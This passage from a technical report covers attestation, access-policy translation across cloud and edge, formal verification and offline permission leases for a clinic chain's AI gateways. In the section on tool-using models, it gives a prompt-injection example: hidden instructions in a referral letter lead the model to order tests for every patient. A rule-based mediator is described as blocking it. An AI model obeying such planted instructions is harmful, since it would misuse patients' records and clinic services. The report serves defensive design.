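If someone changed the second record so that its fingerprint became 6, the sum would be 65 instead of 64, which would reveal the change. An attacker could easily find other records whose fingerprints also add up to 64, but the real method is much harder to fool.

On a system with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100, PAL\*M added less than 11% overhead to common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated tool to check that the protocol meets its security goals under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks. A forged Intel report of the kind TEE.fail produced could therefore carry a false claim about a model.

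A true claim may also be less useful than it sounds. PAL\*M can establish that a model scored 95% on a particular test, but if the test was too easy, the signed score would still be weak evidence of how the model treats patients. PAL\*M would be more useful to the clinic company for proving narrower claims, such as that the model on the gateways came from a named public model and an approved set of notes.

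### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks the cloud as both verifier and relying party. The phone asks for a small set of available servers, which Apple calls nodes. It checks their certificates and compares their software fingerprints with a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass these checks can read it. The decryption keys can't leave a node's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, so someone who copied a node's report still couldn't read the request.

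Since the model needs readable text, Apple tries to make the computation stateless. A node deletes the user's data after returning the answer and regularly recycles the memory used to process it. The Secure Enclave also generates a new random storage key at each reboot and never saves the old one, so anything left on the storage volume becomes unreadable.

Apple's staff can't log in to a node to see what it is doing. The software has no remote shell, debugging mode or general-purpose logging. Only metrics and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the node. These restrictions presumably make faults harder to diagnose, but they remove the easiest way for an administrator to copy someone's request.

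Apple also plans for an attacker who physically breaks into a node. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. In case these checks fail, Apple makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to the compromised node. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, the tokens are anonymous, and only a few nodes can read each request.

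#### What the public log adds

The log lists the fingerprint of every production release, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected. If Apple ran a special version that recorded requests, phones would not use it unless its fingerprint was in the log for everyone to see.

But a fingerprint doesn't let outsiders read the software. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update becomes available, so a release could process requests for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. According to Dittmar and colleagues, researchers also can't rebuild the software from its source code and compare the result, because Apple publishes only part of the source. They have to take the finished programs apart instead, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

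The hardware is harder still to check from outside. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that the guarantees are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A dishonest Apple could in principle certify a fake PCC node. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026, provides some outside evidence. Ernst & Young examined management's statement about the controls over the system that sets up the nodes. An audit like this is useful, but the user has to trust the auditor, whereas the phone checks the log itself.

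#### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Stan's *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (*The Next Web*, 2026) reports that the rebuilt Siri runs there on a custom Gemini-based model with 1.2 trillion weights. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026).

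To keep Google's administrators out, Apple uses confidential virtual machines and also applies its rules on public inspection and staff access to everything from the firmware and host software up to the application. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. The attested keys are kept in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads requests shouldn't expose them directly.

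Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This should make an attack like TEE.fail much harder, because a forged Intel report alone would not be enough. It also partly answers the complaint about Apple's keys, since no single company makes the chips, runs the building and approves the software, though Apple still decides which software its phones will accept.

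Apple announced that PCC on Google Cloud would phase in all of these protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests may have had weaker protection than the published design provides.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that it uses TPUs, Google's AI chips. Devices will be able to check that the server software is authentic before sending personal data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of that software, a technical description and the results of an independent audit. Like Apple's audit, Google's adds an outside opinion, but only on the version assessed. Users would still need the public record to know what is running.

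Until September 2026, both companies described their services as stateless. Google now plans to have its service keep a memory for each user between sessions and across devices. It will store this memory encrypted, and only the user's devices will have the keys. When the model needs the memory, the device will open an encrypted channel to a TEE in the cloud. The TEE will decrypt the data, process the request, save anything new and encrypt the memory again.

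Someone who stole the stored memories without the keys could not read them. But an attacker inside the TEE could read a user's memory whenever that user connected. This could reveal months of earlier conversations, whereas the same break-in at a stateless service would reveal only the current request and whatever the device had sent with it. Any weakness in the attestation is therefore much more serious when the service stores memories.

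### A flaw that attestation missed

Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). The flaw, CVE-2026-20685, was in darwin-init, the program that sets up a node when it starts. When Apple opened the programme, it offered $50,000 to $1 million for PCC findings, according to SecurityWeek.

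Darwin-init downloads software bundles and unpacks them with full administrator rights. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that darwin-init didn't properly check the file names inside some archives, so a crafted name could put a file outside the intended folder. Selmanaj used this flaw to add a settings file that made the node send its telemetry to a server he controlled.

The leaked data included app identifiers, task types, token counts and response times, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. These details could show which app someone was using and roughly how long their prompt was. The reported leak didn't include the text of prompts or answers.

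Selmanaj worked in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs real PCC software in a virtual machine on a researcher's own Mac. There he could supply the node's start-up configuration himself. Including a fingerprint for each download in the configuration was optional, so he left the fingerprints out.

To attack a live server, someone would first have needed to control what the node received while starting up. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) quotes Apple's description of this requirement as "a privileged network position". That probably means a foothold in or near the network that sets up the nodes, which someone who only sends prompts to Siri wouldn't have. The entry rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. Selmanaj didn't test live servers, so it isn't clear whether Apple's other defences would have stopped him.

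Most importantly, attestation wouldn't have revealed the change. It covered the approved software but not the writable files that could alter how that software behaved, so a modified node looked the same as a clean one. A phone would have found the right fingerprint in the public log and sent its request. Apple promises that attestation includes all *code* on a node, but that doesn't help much if a settings file can make approved code send data to the wrong place.

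Erasing the storage volume at reboot didn't solve this either. After setting up the node, darwin-init restarts only the ordinary programs, and the planted file was still there afterward.

Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by validating file paths better. This blocks the route Selmanaj used, but checking paths alone doesn't make attestation cover the writable files. Another flaw that let an attacker write to them could have a similar effect unless Apple has also closed that gap.

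Trail of Bits found the same kind of mistake in WhatsApp's system. The servers loaded some configuration files after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run code that recorded messages. The fingerprint also left out tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have used false tables to access protected memory, and attestation would still have passed.

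The audit found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes and advises them to measure everything a TEE loads and treat anything unmeasured as hostile. The clinics' gateways need the same rule, since Kaiser's attack on Jetson boards also worked through a settings file that a correctly signed program trusted.

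### The objections to private AI clouds

In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, questioned whether TEEs make cloud AI acceptable in encrypted messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) note that people expect end-to-end encryption to prevent the company carrying a message from reading it. They doubt that a TEE meets that expectation when the phone sends messages to a company's server for processing. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone.

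In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, which operates the service. dkg's advice is that anyone who wants AI in their chats should run it locally.

The companies start their case with the fact that the largest models don't fit on a phone. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that TEEs are appealing because one company runs the chip while another secures it. Meta's system works this way, using chips from AMD and NVIDIA, and *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) says it is designed to keep out even Meta's administrators. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that the same protections could make a provider's weights harder to steal.

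It also claims that a subpoena couldn't force a provider to hand over users' queries, which goes too far. Even if the provider has stored no queries, it writes the software, so a court might order it to start storing them. A public log would show that new software had been released but wouldn't prevent the release.

The EFF is right that these systems are weaker than end-to-end encryption. A WhatsApp user who turns on cloud summaries goes from relying on the mathematics of encryption to relying on chips that researchers have broken and code in which auditors found eight serious flaws. The clinics, by contrast, already send their hard cases to a cloud company that can read them, so an attested server is a clear improvement, provided that the gateway sends nothing when attestation fails.

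Better hardware wouldn't settle the question of consent. The EFF wants system-level AI to stay out of encrypted conversations unless users opt in, and it wants users to have an accessible way to turn the AI off. When Dittmar and colleagues examined Apple's AI, users had less control than that over where it ran. Summarising a text or an email used PCC, but the device didn't tell the user when it sent a request there and had no setting to allow only local models.

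## Can one access policy govern both environments?

A clinic gateway can pass attestation while an unauthorized person is using it. The clinic company therefore also needs an access policy, which defines who may do what. It would like to write each rule once and apply it to both the gateways and the cloud.

Suppose the company keeps a copy of its fine-tuned model, which staff call the patient-history model, in a cloud account so that clinicians can use it from home and gateways can download new versions. The company's one rule for the model is that clinicians on shift may query it, but no person may read its weights.

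### Deciding and enforcing

Access-control systems usually separate two jobs. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point carries out the decision. For example, when a clinician sends a question from home, a proxy in front of the model holds the question and checks with the decision point whether the clinician may query that model. The proxy forwards the question only if the decision point allows it.

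This separation lets the company change a rule without rewriting the application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules written into application code are hard to get right and hard to audit, since a programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly.

A correct access decision is useless if someone can bypass the point that enforces it. In *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Chandramouli and Butcher (2023) say that enforcement must be impossible to bypass, verifiable and independent of the application's code. In the cloud account, staff can reach the stored weights only through the provider's storage service, which checks every read. On a gateway, the weights are also a file on a disk in a back room, so someone who has the disk can bypass the access check.

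### How one rule gets two meanings

The two environments identify people differently. The cloud identifies Dr Okafor by a temporary session of a role called "clinician", while the gateway identifies her by a user name and a list of groups. Program identities also vary between cloud providers. AWS uses roles, Google uses service accounts and Azure uses service principals, according to *MLOPS in a multicloud environment* (2024). Chandramouli and Butcher note that such identities often belong to one domain, which makes it hard to deploy the same rules across cloud and local systems. They recommend one consistent set of names for the whole organisation.

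With workload identity federation, a program on the gateway sends a credential from its own issuer to the cloud's token service, which checks it and returns a token that the cloud accepts. But *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out that someone has to register each outside issuer by hand. If every gateway issued its own credentials, the clinic company would have to register 200 issuers and keep them up to date. A single issuer at headquarters would need only one registration, but an attacker who took it over could impersonate every gateway.

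Even a "list" permission can grant different access in the cloud and on the gateways. In AWS's storage service, permission to list a folder reveals the names of the files but not their contents. In Kubernetes, the software that manages programs on the clinics' gateways, permission to list secrets reveals the secrets themselves, as Kubernetes' *Authorization* warns. An engineer who copied a harmless "list" permission from the cloud to the gateway could expose the key to the model.

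Defaults can differ within a single platform. Kubernetes authorisation refuses any request that no rule allows. Admission control, a later check on the contents of the request, accepts anything that no rule rejects. A list of approved programs therefore excludes all others at the authorisation stage, but would block nothing if moved unchanged to admission control.

The platforms also settle conflicts differently. If one AWS rule allows a request and another denies it, the denial wins, according to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*. Kubernetes can check a request against several authorisers in order, stopping at the first one that approves or denies it. If the built-in roles come first and approve the request, Kubernetes never queries the company's own decision service, even if that service would have refused. Changing the order of authorisers in a configuration file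 can therefore change which requests are allowed.

### The clinic rule, written twice

AWS policies use a format called JSON, but in simplified form the cloud version could look like this:

```
Allow  sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint  on endpoint/patient-history
       if the caller's session has the tag on-shift = yes

Deny   s3:GetObject  on clinic-models/patient-history/*
       unless the caller is role/model-server
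```

The first part lets clinicians send questions to the running model. The second blocks everyone from downloading the weights, except the program that serves the model. The company attaches the denial to the storage itself, so it covers every caller, not only clinicians.

The gateway version needs two separate mechanisms, because Kubernetes checks only requests to its own control interface. A clinician's question goes straight to the model, so a proxy has to check it:

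```
Proxy in front of the model:
       allow POST /query if the user's groups include clinicians-on-shift

Kubernetes roles in the namespace patient-history:
       model-server may get secret/model-key
       people have no role
```

A namespace is a section of a Kubernetes system with its own programs, secrets and permissions. The line about people means only that nobody has given them access. It isn't really a rule, because Kubernetes roles can only add permissions. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that roles have no "deny" rules.

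| Part of the rule | Meaning in the cloud account | Meaning on the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinicians" | Anyone who can start a session in the clinician role | Anyone the login system puts in the right group |
| "On shift" | A tag set when the session starts | A group listed in the login credential |
| "May query" | A named action that the provider checks | A web request that the proxy checks |
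| "No person" | Every caller except the serving program | Everyone who hasn't received a role that reaches the weights |
| "Read its weights" | Download the stored file | Read the file, its key or the serving program's memory |

Both versions determine a clinician's shift status only at login, but cloud and gateway credentials may last for different lengths of time. If cloud sessions last one hour and gateway logins last twelve, a doctor who logs in to both at 5:50 pm and finishes work at 6 pm can use the cloud copy until 6:50 pm and the gateway until 5:50 the next morning.

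A more serious difference appears when someone grants too much access by mistake. Suppose the company hires a contractor to investigate crashes and gives them permission to read all stored files in the cloud and to start programs in the model's namespace on the gateway. The denial in the cloud still protects the weights. But on the gateway, anyone who can start programs in a namespace may be able to attach secrets and storage volumes meant for other programs there, so the contractor could read the weights without breaking any written rule.

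The company could also weaken the cloud version by leaving out the denial and not granting access. According to AWS, a storage rule that directly allows a session can take effect even if the other policies that apply to that session don't allow the request. Encrypting the weights adds protection because AWS's key service requires the key's own policy to allow access explicitly, and the company could name only the serving program in that policy.

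"No person" also has to cover people who can act through the serving program. Anyone who can run their own code under that program's identity can read whatever it reads, on the device or in the cloud. A careful translation therefore has to restrict who can change or start the program, a restriction that is missing from the original sentence.

The company could get closer to an explicit denial on the gateway by placing its own decision service first in the Kubernetes chain. But members of the built-in `system:masters` group bypass it, along with every role restriction. Someone with full administrator rights on the machine can read the decrypted weights from memory without sending Kubernetes a request. A cloud customer's administrator can also remove the denial, but only by changing the policy, which the provider can log and a second person can review.

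### Three ways to share a policy

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Central decision service | Both sides get answers from the same rules and records | Whether each side asks, and how it describes the request |
| One policy language, evaluated locally | The same policy gives the same answer for the same input | The version of the policy and the data on each machine |
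| Translation into native rules | Each platform uses its own enforcement mechanism | The meaning of the rules after translation |

#### A central decision service

In this design, the cloud and all 200 gateways send their access requests to one decision point. The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) announced a standard for these messages in January 2026. The standard lets enforcement points from one supplier work with decision points from another. But it does not specify the policy language or the design of the decision point, so two services that both follow it can return different decisions for the same request.

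Using a single service to decide access is useful when staff change roles or leave, though changes may not take effect immediately. By default, Kubernetes caches an outside decision service's approvals for five minutes and its refusals for 30 seconds, so a technician could keep some access for up to five minutes after the company withdrew it.

The gateway also needs a rule for when the service doesn't respond. Kubernetes can reject the request or treat the failure as "no opinion" and pass the request to the next authoriser, which might approve it. Rejecting is safer for the weights, but doing the same for every clinical query could leave doctors without the model during an internet failure. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that a single control plane (the part that sets and distributes rules) can turn separate sites into a "single failure domain". They prefer one control plane for each cluster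 of machines, with a global one distributing uniform rules to all of them. The clinics could use this arrangement, with headquarters running the global control plane, but their gateways would sometimes have outdated rules.

#### One language on both sides

The company can also put the same policy file on every machine and evaluate it there. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose decision engine, uses a language called Rego for this. Cedar is a more restricted language that AWS developed and released as open source. In Cedar, the clinic rule could be:

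```
permit (principal in Team::"clinicians",
        action == Action::"query",
        resource == Model::"patient-history")
when { principal.onShift };

forbid (principal is Person,
        action == Action::"readWeights",
        resource == Model::"patient-history");
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, regardless of their order. If the contractor later gets a broad permit, the forbid rule still applies, so this version avoids the main problem with Kubernetes roles.

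According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's engine ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. This is reasonable for a permit rule, because ignoring it can only reduce access. But suppose the company wrote the forbid rule to check an `employeeType` field, and the contractor's record had no such field. Cedar would ignore the forbid rule, and a broad permit rule could then let the contractor read the weights. Cedar's validator can catch this kind of error in advance by comparing the rules with a schema, which lists the types of people, actions and data that can appear.

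Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego in tests on three example applications. This difference matters little for the clinics' queries, since a language model takes seconds to answer. The bigger advantage of a restricted language is that a computer can analyse it.

Machines that evaluate the same policy locally can still reach different decisions because their data may differ. If the shift schedule reaches headquarters at 8 am and a gateway at 9 am, identical Cedar policy files can give different answers during that hour.

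#### Translation into native rules

A translator takes one central policy and generates AWS policies, Kubernetes roles and any other rules each platform requires. The company doesn't have to install another decision engine, and each platform keeps enforcing its rules if the central system fails. But the translator has to preserve the meaning of every prohibition, even though some platforms may have no way to express one.

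*Brain API* (2026), which describes a system meant to apply one set of rules across different platforms, gives some evidence of how hard this is. The system's developers built the policy stage around Kubernetes admission control, then tested it on Cedar's published examples. They had assumed that anything not forbidden was allowed, which would have silently reversed the intent of Cedar policies.

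With support for both defaults, the system agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests. It never allowed a request that Cedar denied, which is the more important error to avoid. However, 71 of the 81 correct answers were denials, so a system that refused everything would have scored 88%. The system allowed seven of the ten requests that Cedar allowed. Its rule language could express less than a quarter of the authorisation policy, because it could only compare a field with a fixed value. Many Cedar rules compare one record with another, such as "A clinician may see patients registered at their own clinic".

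For the clinics, the best choice is probably to use Cedar or a similar language for queries and native rules for storage and keys. The company would still need to test the native rules by trying forbidden requests on each platform, since the Cedar file doesn't show whether those rules work.

### What a proof can cover

Testing can only check the requests that someone thinks of, whereas formal analysis can cover every request the schema allows. Let $\mathrm{sem}(P)$ be the set of requests that a policy $P$ permits, and let $B$ be the set of requests in which a person reads the weights. The company wants to prove that the two have nothing in common:

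$$\mathrm{sem}(P) \cap B = \varnothing$$

Cedar's symbolic compiler turns this question into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for a case where the formula is true. If no such case exists, the company has its proof. Otherwise, the solver returns a request that breaks the rule.

The same method can show whether a rewritten policy permits exactly the same requests as the old one. In Cutler and colleagues' example, someone rewrites a rule that stops interns from creating to-do lists. The solver finds that the new version also stops interns from viewing lists they own, and adding one condition fixes this. Encoding and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average, fast enough to check every proposed change before it reaches a clinic.

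AWS's Zelkova tool analyses native AWS policies by automated reasoning. Azure has received much less analysis of this kind, according to *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025). Proving that an AWS policy and a set of Kubernetes roles are equivalent would first require modelling both systems in one logic, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

#### The proof can be about the wrong rule

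A proof doesn't show that the company wrote down what it meant. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band members download an album. If the schema gives users a role called "band member", members of any band can download it. The schema has to link the album to her band to limit downloads to that band's members. Later checks would not reveal the mistake in the first version.

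The clinic rule has the same problem, because `onShift` doesn't specify a clinic. With a yes-or-no field, a nurse on shift in one clinic could use the gateway to ask about patients in another, even though the proof about the weights would still hold.

AutoCedar has a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approve the schema and the meaning of each requirement in small pieces. A language model then writes the policy, and a verifier returns any errors to the model with a counterexample. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In the other 22 cases, the policy passed verification but wasn't equivalent to the correct one. A clinic that lets a model draft its rules should therefore have a person who knows the clinic's work approve what the rules mean.

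#### The engine and the machine remain

Cutler and colleagues' proof also applies to a mathematical model of Cedar written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but the engine that makes decisions is a separate program in Rust. They compare the two by running large numbers of random inputs through both, which gives good evidence that they match but doesn't prove it. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a design that closes this gap by generating the enforcement code from the rules and checking that code by machine, though the design can express fewer rules than Cedar. With Open Policy Agent, the company has to trust the engine.

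Even a fully verified policy engine can block only the requests it receives. A burglar who copies a gateway's disk, or malware that reads the serving program's memory, bypasses the engine. On the gateway, the second half of the clinic rule therefore depends on disk encryption, locked debug ports and any TEE that holds the key.

### How often the rules are wrong

Most organisations have to manage both on-premises and cloud systems. In a survey of 1,025 IT and security professionals, 82% reported using both, according to THE Journal's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025).

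The Cloud Security Alliance's *Legacy Operating Models Can't Keep Pace With IT Complexity* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 515 professionals about misconfigured security policies in hybrid and multi-cloud environments. In the past year, 65% had at least one outage of a business-critical application caused by a misconfigured policy, and 46% had two or more, by their own account. Several teams typically shared responsibility for security policies, and 92% of respondents had at least some difficulty getting one accurate view of them. AlgoSec, which sells software for managing these policies, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the results may somewhat overstate the problem.

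An outage usually means that a rule blocked something people needed, and they notice quickly. A rule that allows too much can stay in place until a review or a break-in exposes it, as *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) explains. For the clinics, rules that allow too much are the greater danger to the weights, and surveys of outages mostly miss them.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compares the code of 789 open-source AWS Lambda applications with the permissions their developers wrote. Of these applications, 47.7% had permissions they didn't need. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two. Wildcards explain much of this gap, since the entry `s3:*` alone grants 106 storage actions. Policies written for a whole application granted 96 times the necessary permissions, compared with 3.6 times for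 policies written for each function. This is a good reason not to give every program on a gateway the same role.

The evidence for the gateway's side is weaker. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorted 2,613 posts on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and found that access and privileges were the largest category, at 23.8%. What people ask about may not match the mistakes in running systems. None of these studies checked whether the same rule had the same meaning on an edge device and in the cloud, so the frequency of such mismatches is unknown.

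### When the model makes the request

A model that can use tools also needs permission to act. The clinics' model might look up a record, order a blood test or send a case to the cloud. If a referral letter contains hidden instructions, the model could try to do any of these things with valid credentials.

Microsoft's rule-based mediator is meant to prevent this. It must approve each action the model recommends, and its rules limit which actions are available, what details they can include and how often the model can request them. The mediator releases a credential only after approving the action.

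For example, the mediator could let the model order standard blood tests for the patient whose record is open, up to five times per consultation. If the letter contained instructions to order tests for everyone in the clinic and the model tried to comply, the mediator would refuse.

The mediator also has to check which user the model's request is for. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend checking both the service that sends a request and the user behind it. Suppose the larger cloud model sends a gateway a request for a patient's notes. If the gateway checks only that the model may request notes, a receptionist could use the model to see records that they can't open themselves. The request should succeed only if both the model and the receptionist have permission.

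In a split deployment, the company needs this control on both sides. A gateway's mediator might forbid the model from emailing patient records but allow it to send a hard case to the cloud. If the cloud model has an email tool and looser rules, it could email the notes that the gateway was protecting. The permission to send a case should therefore carry limits that the cloud mediator also enforces, such as "use these notes only to answer this question". The clinic company would have to get the cloud company to agree to those limits in the contract and enforce them in software.

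Microsoft wants attestation to cover the mediator, since an attacker who controls a gateway could otherwise replace the mediator. It also acknowledges that a permitted action can still be harmful. A mediator can check that a prescription is for the right patient and below the maximum dose, yet still approve a drug that is wrong for that patient. For actions with serious or irreversible effects, Microsoft recommends independent approval or a physical safeguard. In the clinics, that would mean a doctor signing every prescription. A message to an approved laboratory is harder to control, because the model could put a patient's whole history in the comments box.

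### Who answers for which half

Cloud providers usually publish "shared responsibility" terms. The provider secures the buildings, hardware and underlying platform, while the customer is responsible for its data, accounts and access rules. If the clinic company gives a contractor permission to download the weights, the provider has still met its obligations under those terms.

AWS can change customers' effective access rules without any action on their part, because it offers ready-made policies that it can update itself. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support staff, who were meant to see only information about those files.

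On the gateways, the clinic company takes over most of the provider's half as well.

| Task | Model in the company's cloud account | Model on the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and the machine | Cloud provider | Clinic company |
| Fix flaws in the firmware | Cloud provider | The gateway's maker issues the fix, and the clinic company installs it |
| Decide who may query the model | Clinic company | Clinic company |
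| Enforce that decision | Cloud provider's software, as the customer configures it | Software that the clinic company configures and has to protect |

For the larger model, the cloud company also has to protect its own weights.

#### NIST guidance

NIST's zero-trust guidance helps with the technical side of this division. Its main document, SP 800-207, advises organisations not to trust a user or device merely because of its location or owner. For the clinics, a request from a gateway on the company's own network needs the same checks as one from outside. Chandramouli and Butcher's SP 800-207A extends this to applications that run in several places, and recommends encrypting every connection, giving services short-lived credentials and checking permissions for each request.

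Private organisations can follow the guidance voluntarily. It assigns jobs to components, such as proxies and control planes, but doesn't establish which company is liable when one fails. It also assumes software that can enforce rules between small services, which a basic clinic gateway might not have.

NIST is also developing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five uses that the overlays will cover, including language-model assistants and agents, but none is specifically about dividing a system between a device and the cloud. The latest draft NIST lists is a January 2026 outline for predictive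 AI, so the clinics can't yet use the project as a checklist for a language model.

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places legal duties on companies that sell products with digital elements, including connected devices and installed software. Most of the act won't apply until December 2027, according to Heaton's *The EU clock that starts on Friday* (2026). The duty to report problems took effect on 11 September 2026.

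Manufacturers now have to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The report goes to a national response team and normally reaches the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time.

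If thieves started using a boot flaw to unlock gateways sold in the EU, their manufacturer would have to report the flaw. The clinic company wouldn't have this duty as a buyer, but it could if it sold its own gateways to other clinics.

The Act treats the two halves of a split deployment differently. Heaton explains that it covers products but generally not hosting or software that companies provide purely as a service. However, it counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing software and the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. A gateway maker that supplies its own cloud model for hard cases could therefore be responsible for both halves. If the clinic company buys the gateway and a general-purpose cloud model separately, the Act probably covers only the gateway. The Act also excludes products that fall under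 the EU's medical-device regulation, and a gateway whose model advises on treatment could be one of them.

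## What happens to permissions when the device is offline?

A clinic gateway without an internet connection can't receive notice that the company has dismissed a doctor, revoked a tablet's access or reported the gateway itself stolen. If the gateway keeps working, it may grant access that the company has already withdrawn. If it stops, the clinic loses its local model during an outage, when staff can't reach the larger cloud model either. The gateway also can't reliably distinguish a cut cable from a thief deliberately keeping it offline.

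Microsoft warns that disconnected edge systems can't rely on the cloud for live revocation, policy updates or threat detection, so they have to keep checking and enforcing rules locally. The designer has to decide how long a device may act on old information when it does this.

### Leases, cached policies and signed tokens

The clinic company could lease the model's decryption key to each gateway and renew the lease whenever the gateway is online and passes attestation. When the lease runs out, the gateway's software erases the key and the model stops. The company can revoke access without reaching the gateway by not renewing the lease.

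A cached policy is a local copy of the access rules and the staff lists they depend on. It doesn't expire unless the company sets an expiry date, so a gateway could keep applying last month's rules for as long as it stays offline.

A signed token covers one person or program. When Dr Okafor logs in, headquarters issues her a token, which is a signed statement that she is a clinician on shift until 6 pm. The gateway can check the signature offline because it already has headquarters' public key. If the company dismisses her at noon during an outage, the token still works until 6 pm. After 6 pm the gateway rejects it, but the doctor on the evening shift can't get a token until the connection returns.

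Certificates can work as leases too. Greengrass, AWS's software for edge devices, gives a gateway a certificate that proves its identity to nearby equipment. According to AWS, this certificate expires after seven days by default, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy to impersonate the gateway.

### How long should the lease be?

If a gateway renews its lease continuously while online, it always has $L$ hours left when the connection drops. A thief who keeps the gateway offline can therefore use it for up to $L$ hours. A shorter lease gives the thief less time but locks more clinics out of their own model during outages.

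Assume that outages last four hours on average and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The chance that an outage outlasts the lease is then

$$P(T > L) = e^{-L/4}$$

where $T$ is the length of the outage. If each of the 200 clinics has six outages a year, the chain has 1,200 in total:

| Lease | Chance that an outage outlasts it | Lockouts a year in the whole chain | Longest use by a thief |
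|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 37% | About 440 | 4 hours |
| 8 hours | 14% | About 160 | 8 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.25% | About 3 | 24 hours |
| 48 hours | 0.0006% | Less than one a century | 48 hours |

Extending the lease from 8 hours to 24 prevents nearly 160 lockouts a year, but gives a thief 16 more hours to use a stolen device's permissions. Extending it to 48 hours prevents only about three more lockouts a year, so 24 hours looks like a sensible choice.

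However, real outages may not follow this distribution. Suppose 95% of them are short faults that average two hours, and the other 5% are serious ones, such as a severed cable, that average 42 hours. The average is still four hours, but the chance that an outage outlasts a 24-hour lease rises from 0.25% to 2.8%, or about 34 lockouts a year. For an 8-hour lease, the chance falls from 14% to about 6%. The company should use its own outage records and focus mainly on the longest outages.

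In practice, if the gateway renews an 8-hour lease once an hour, it may have only seven hours left when the connection drops, which raises the chance of a lockout from 14% to as much as 17%. A backup connection over the mobile network might help more than any change to the lease, since the gateway could still renew while the cable was down.

### Restarting without a connection

A thief normally has to unplug the gateway to steal it. If the gateway keeps the model key only in memory, unplugging it erases the key, and the thief gets none of the $L$ hours unless they keep the power on with a battery. But if a clinic's power and internet fail together and only the power comes back, the gateway can't start its model.

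Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software on a customer's premises, can keep programs running for up to seven days without a connection, according to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*. By default, a machine that reboots during that time can't rejoin its cluster until the connection returns, because it can't refresh its authentication key. Customers can choose to allow offline restarts for up to seven days.

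The clinic company could do something similar, with a 24-hour lease for a gateway that has stayed on and a much shorter lease, or no lease, for one that has lost power. It could also approve restarts by phone. The gateway would display a random number, a staff member would read it to headquarters, and headquarters would reply with a short code that works only for that number and that gateway. Headquarters should call back on the clinic's known phone number, since a thief could claim to be the receptionist.

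### If the attacker turns back the clock

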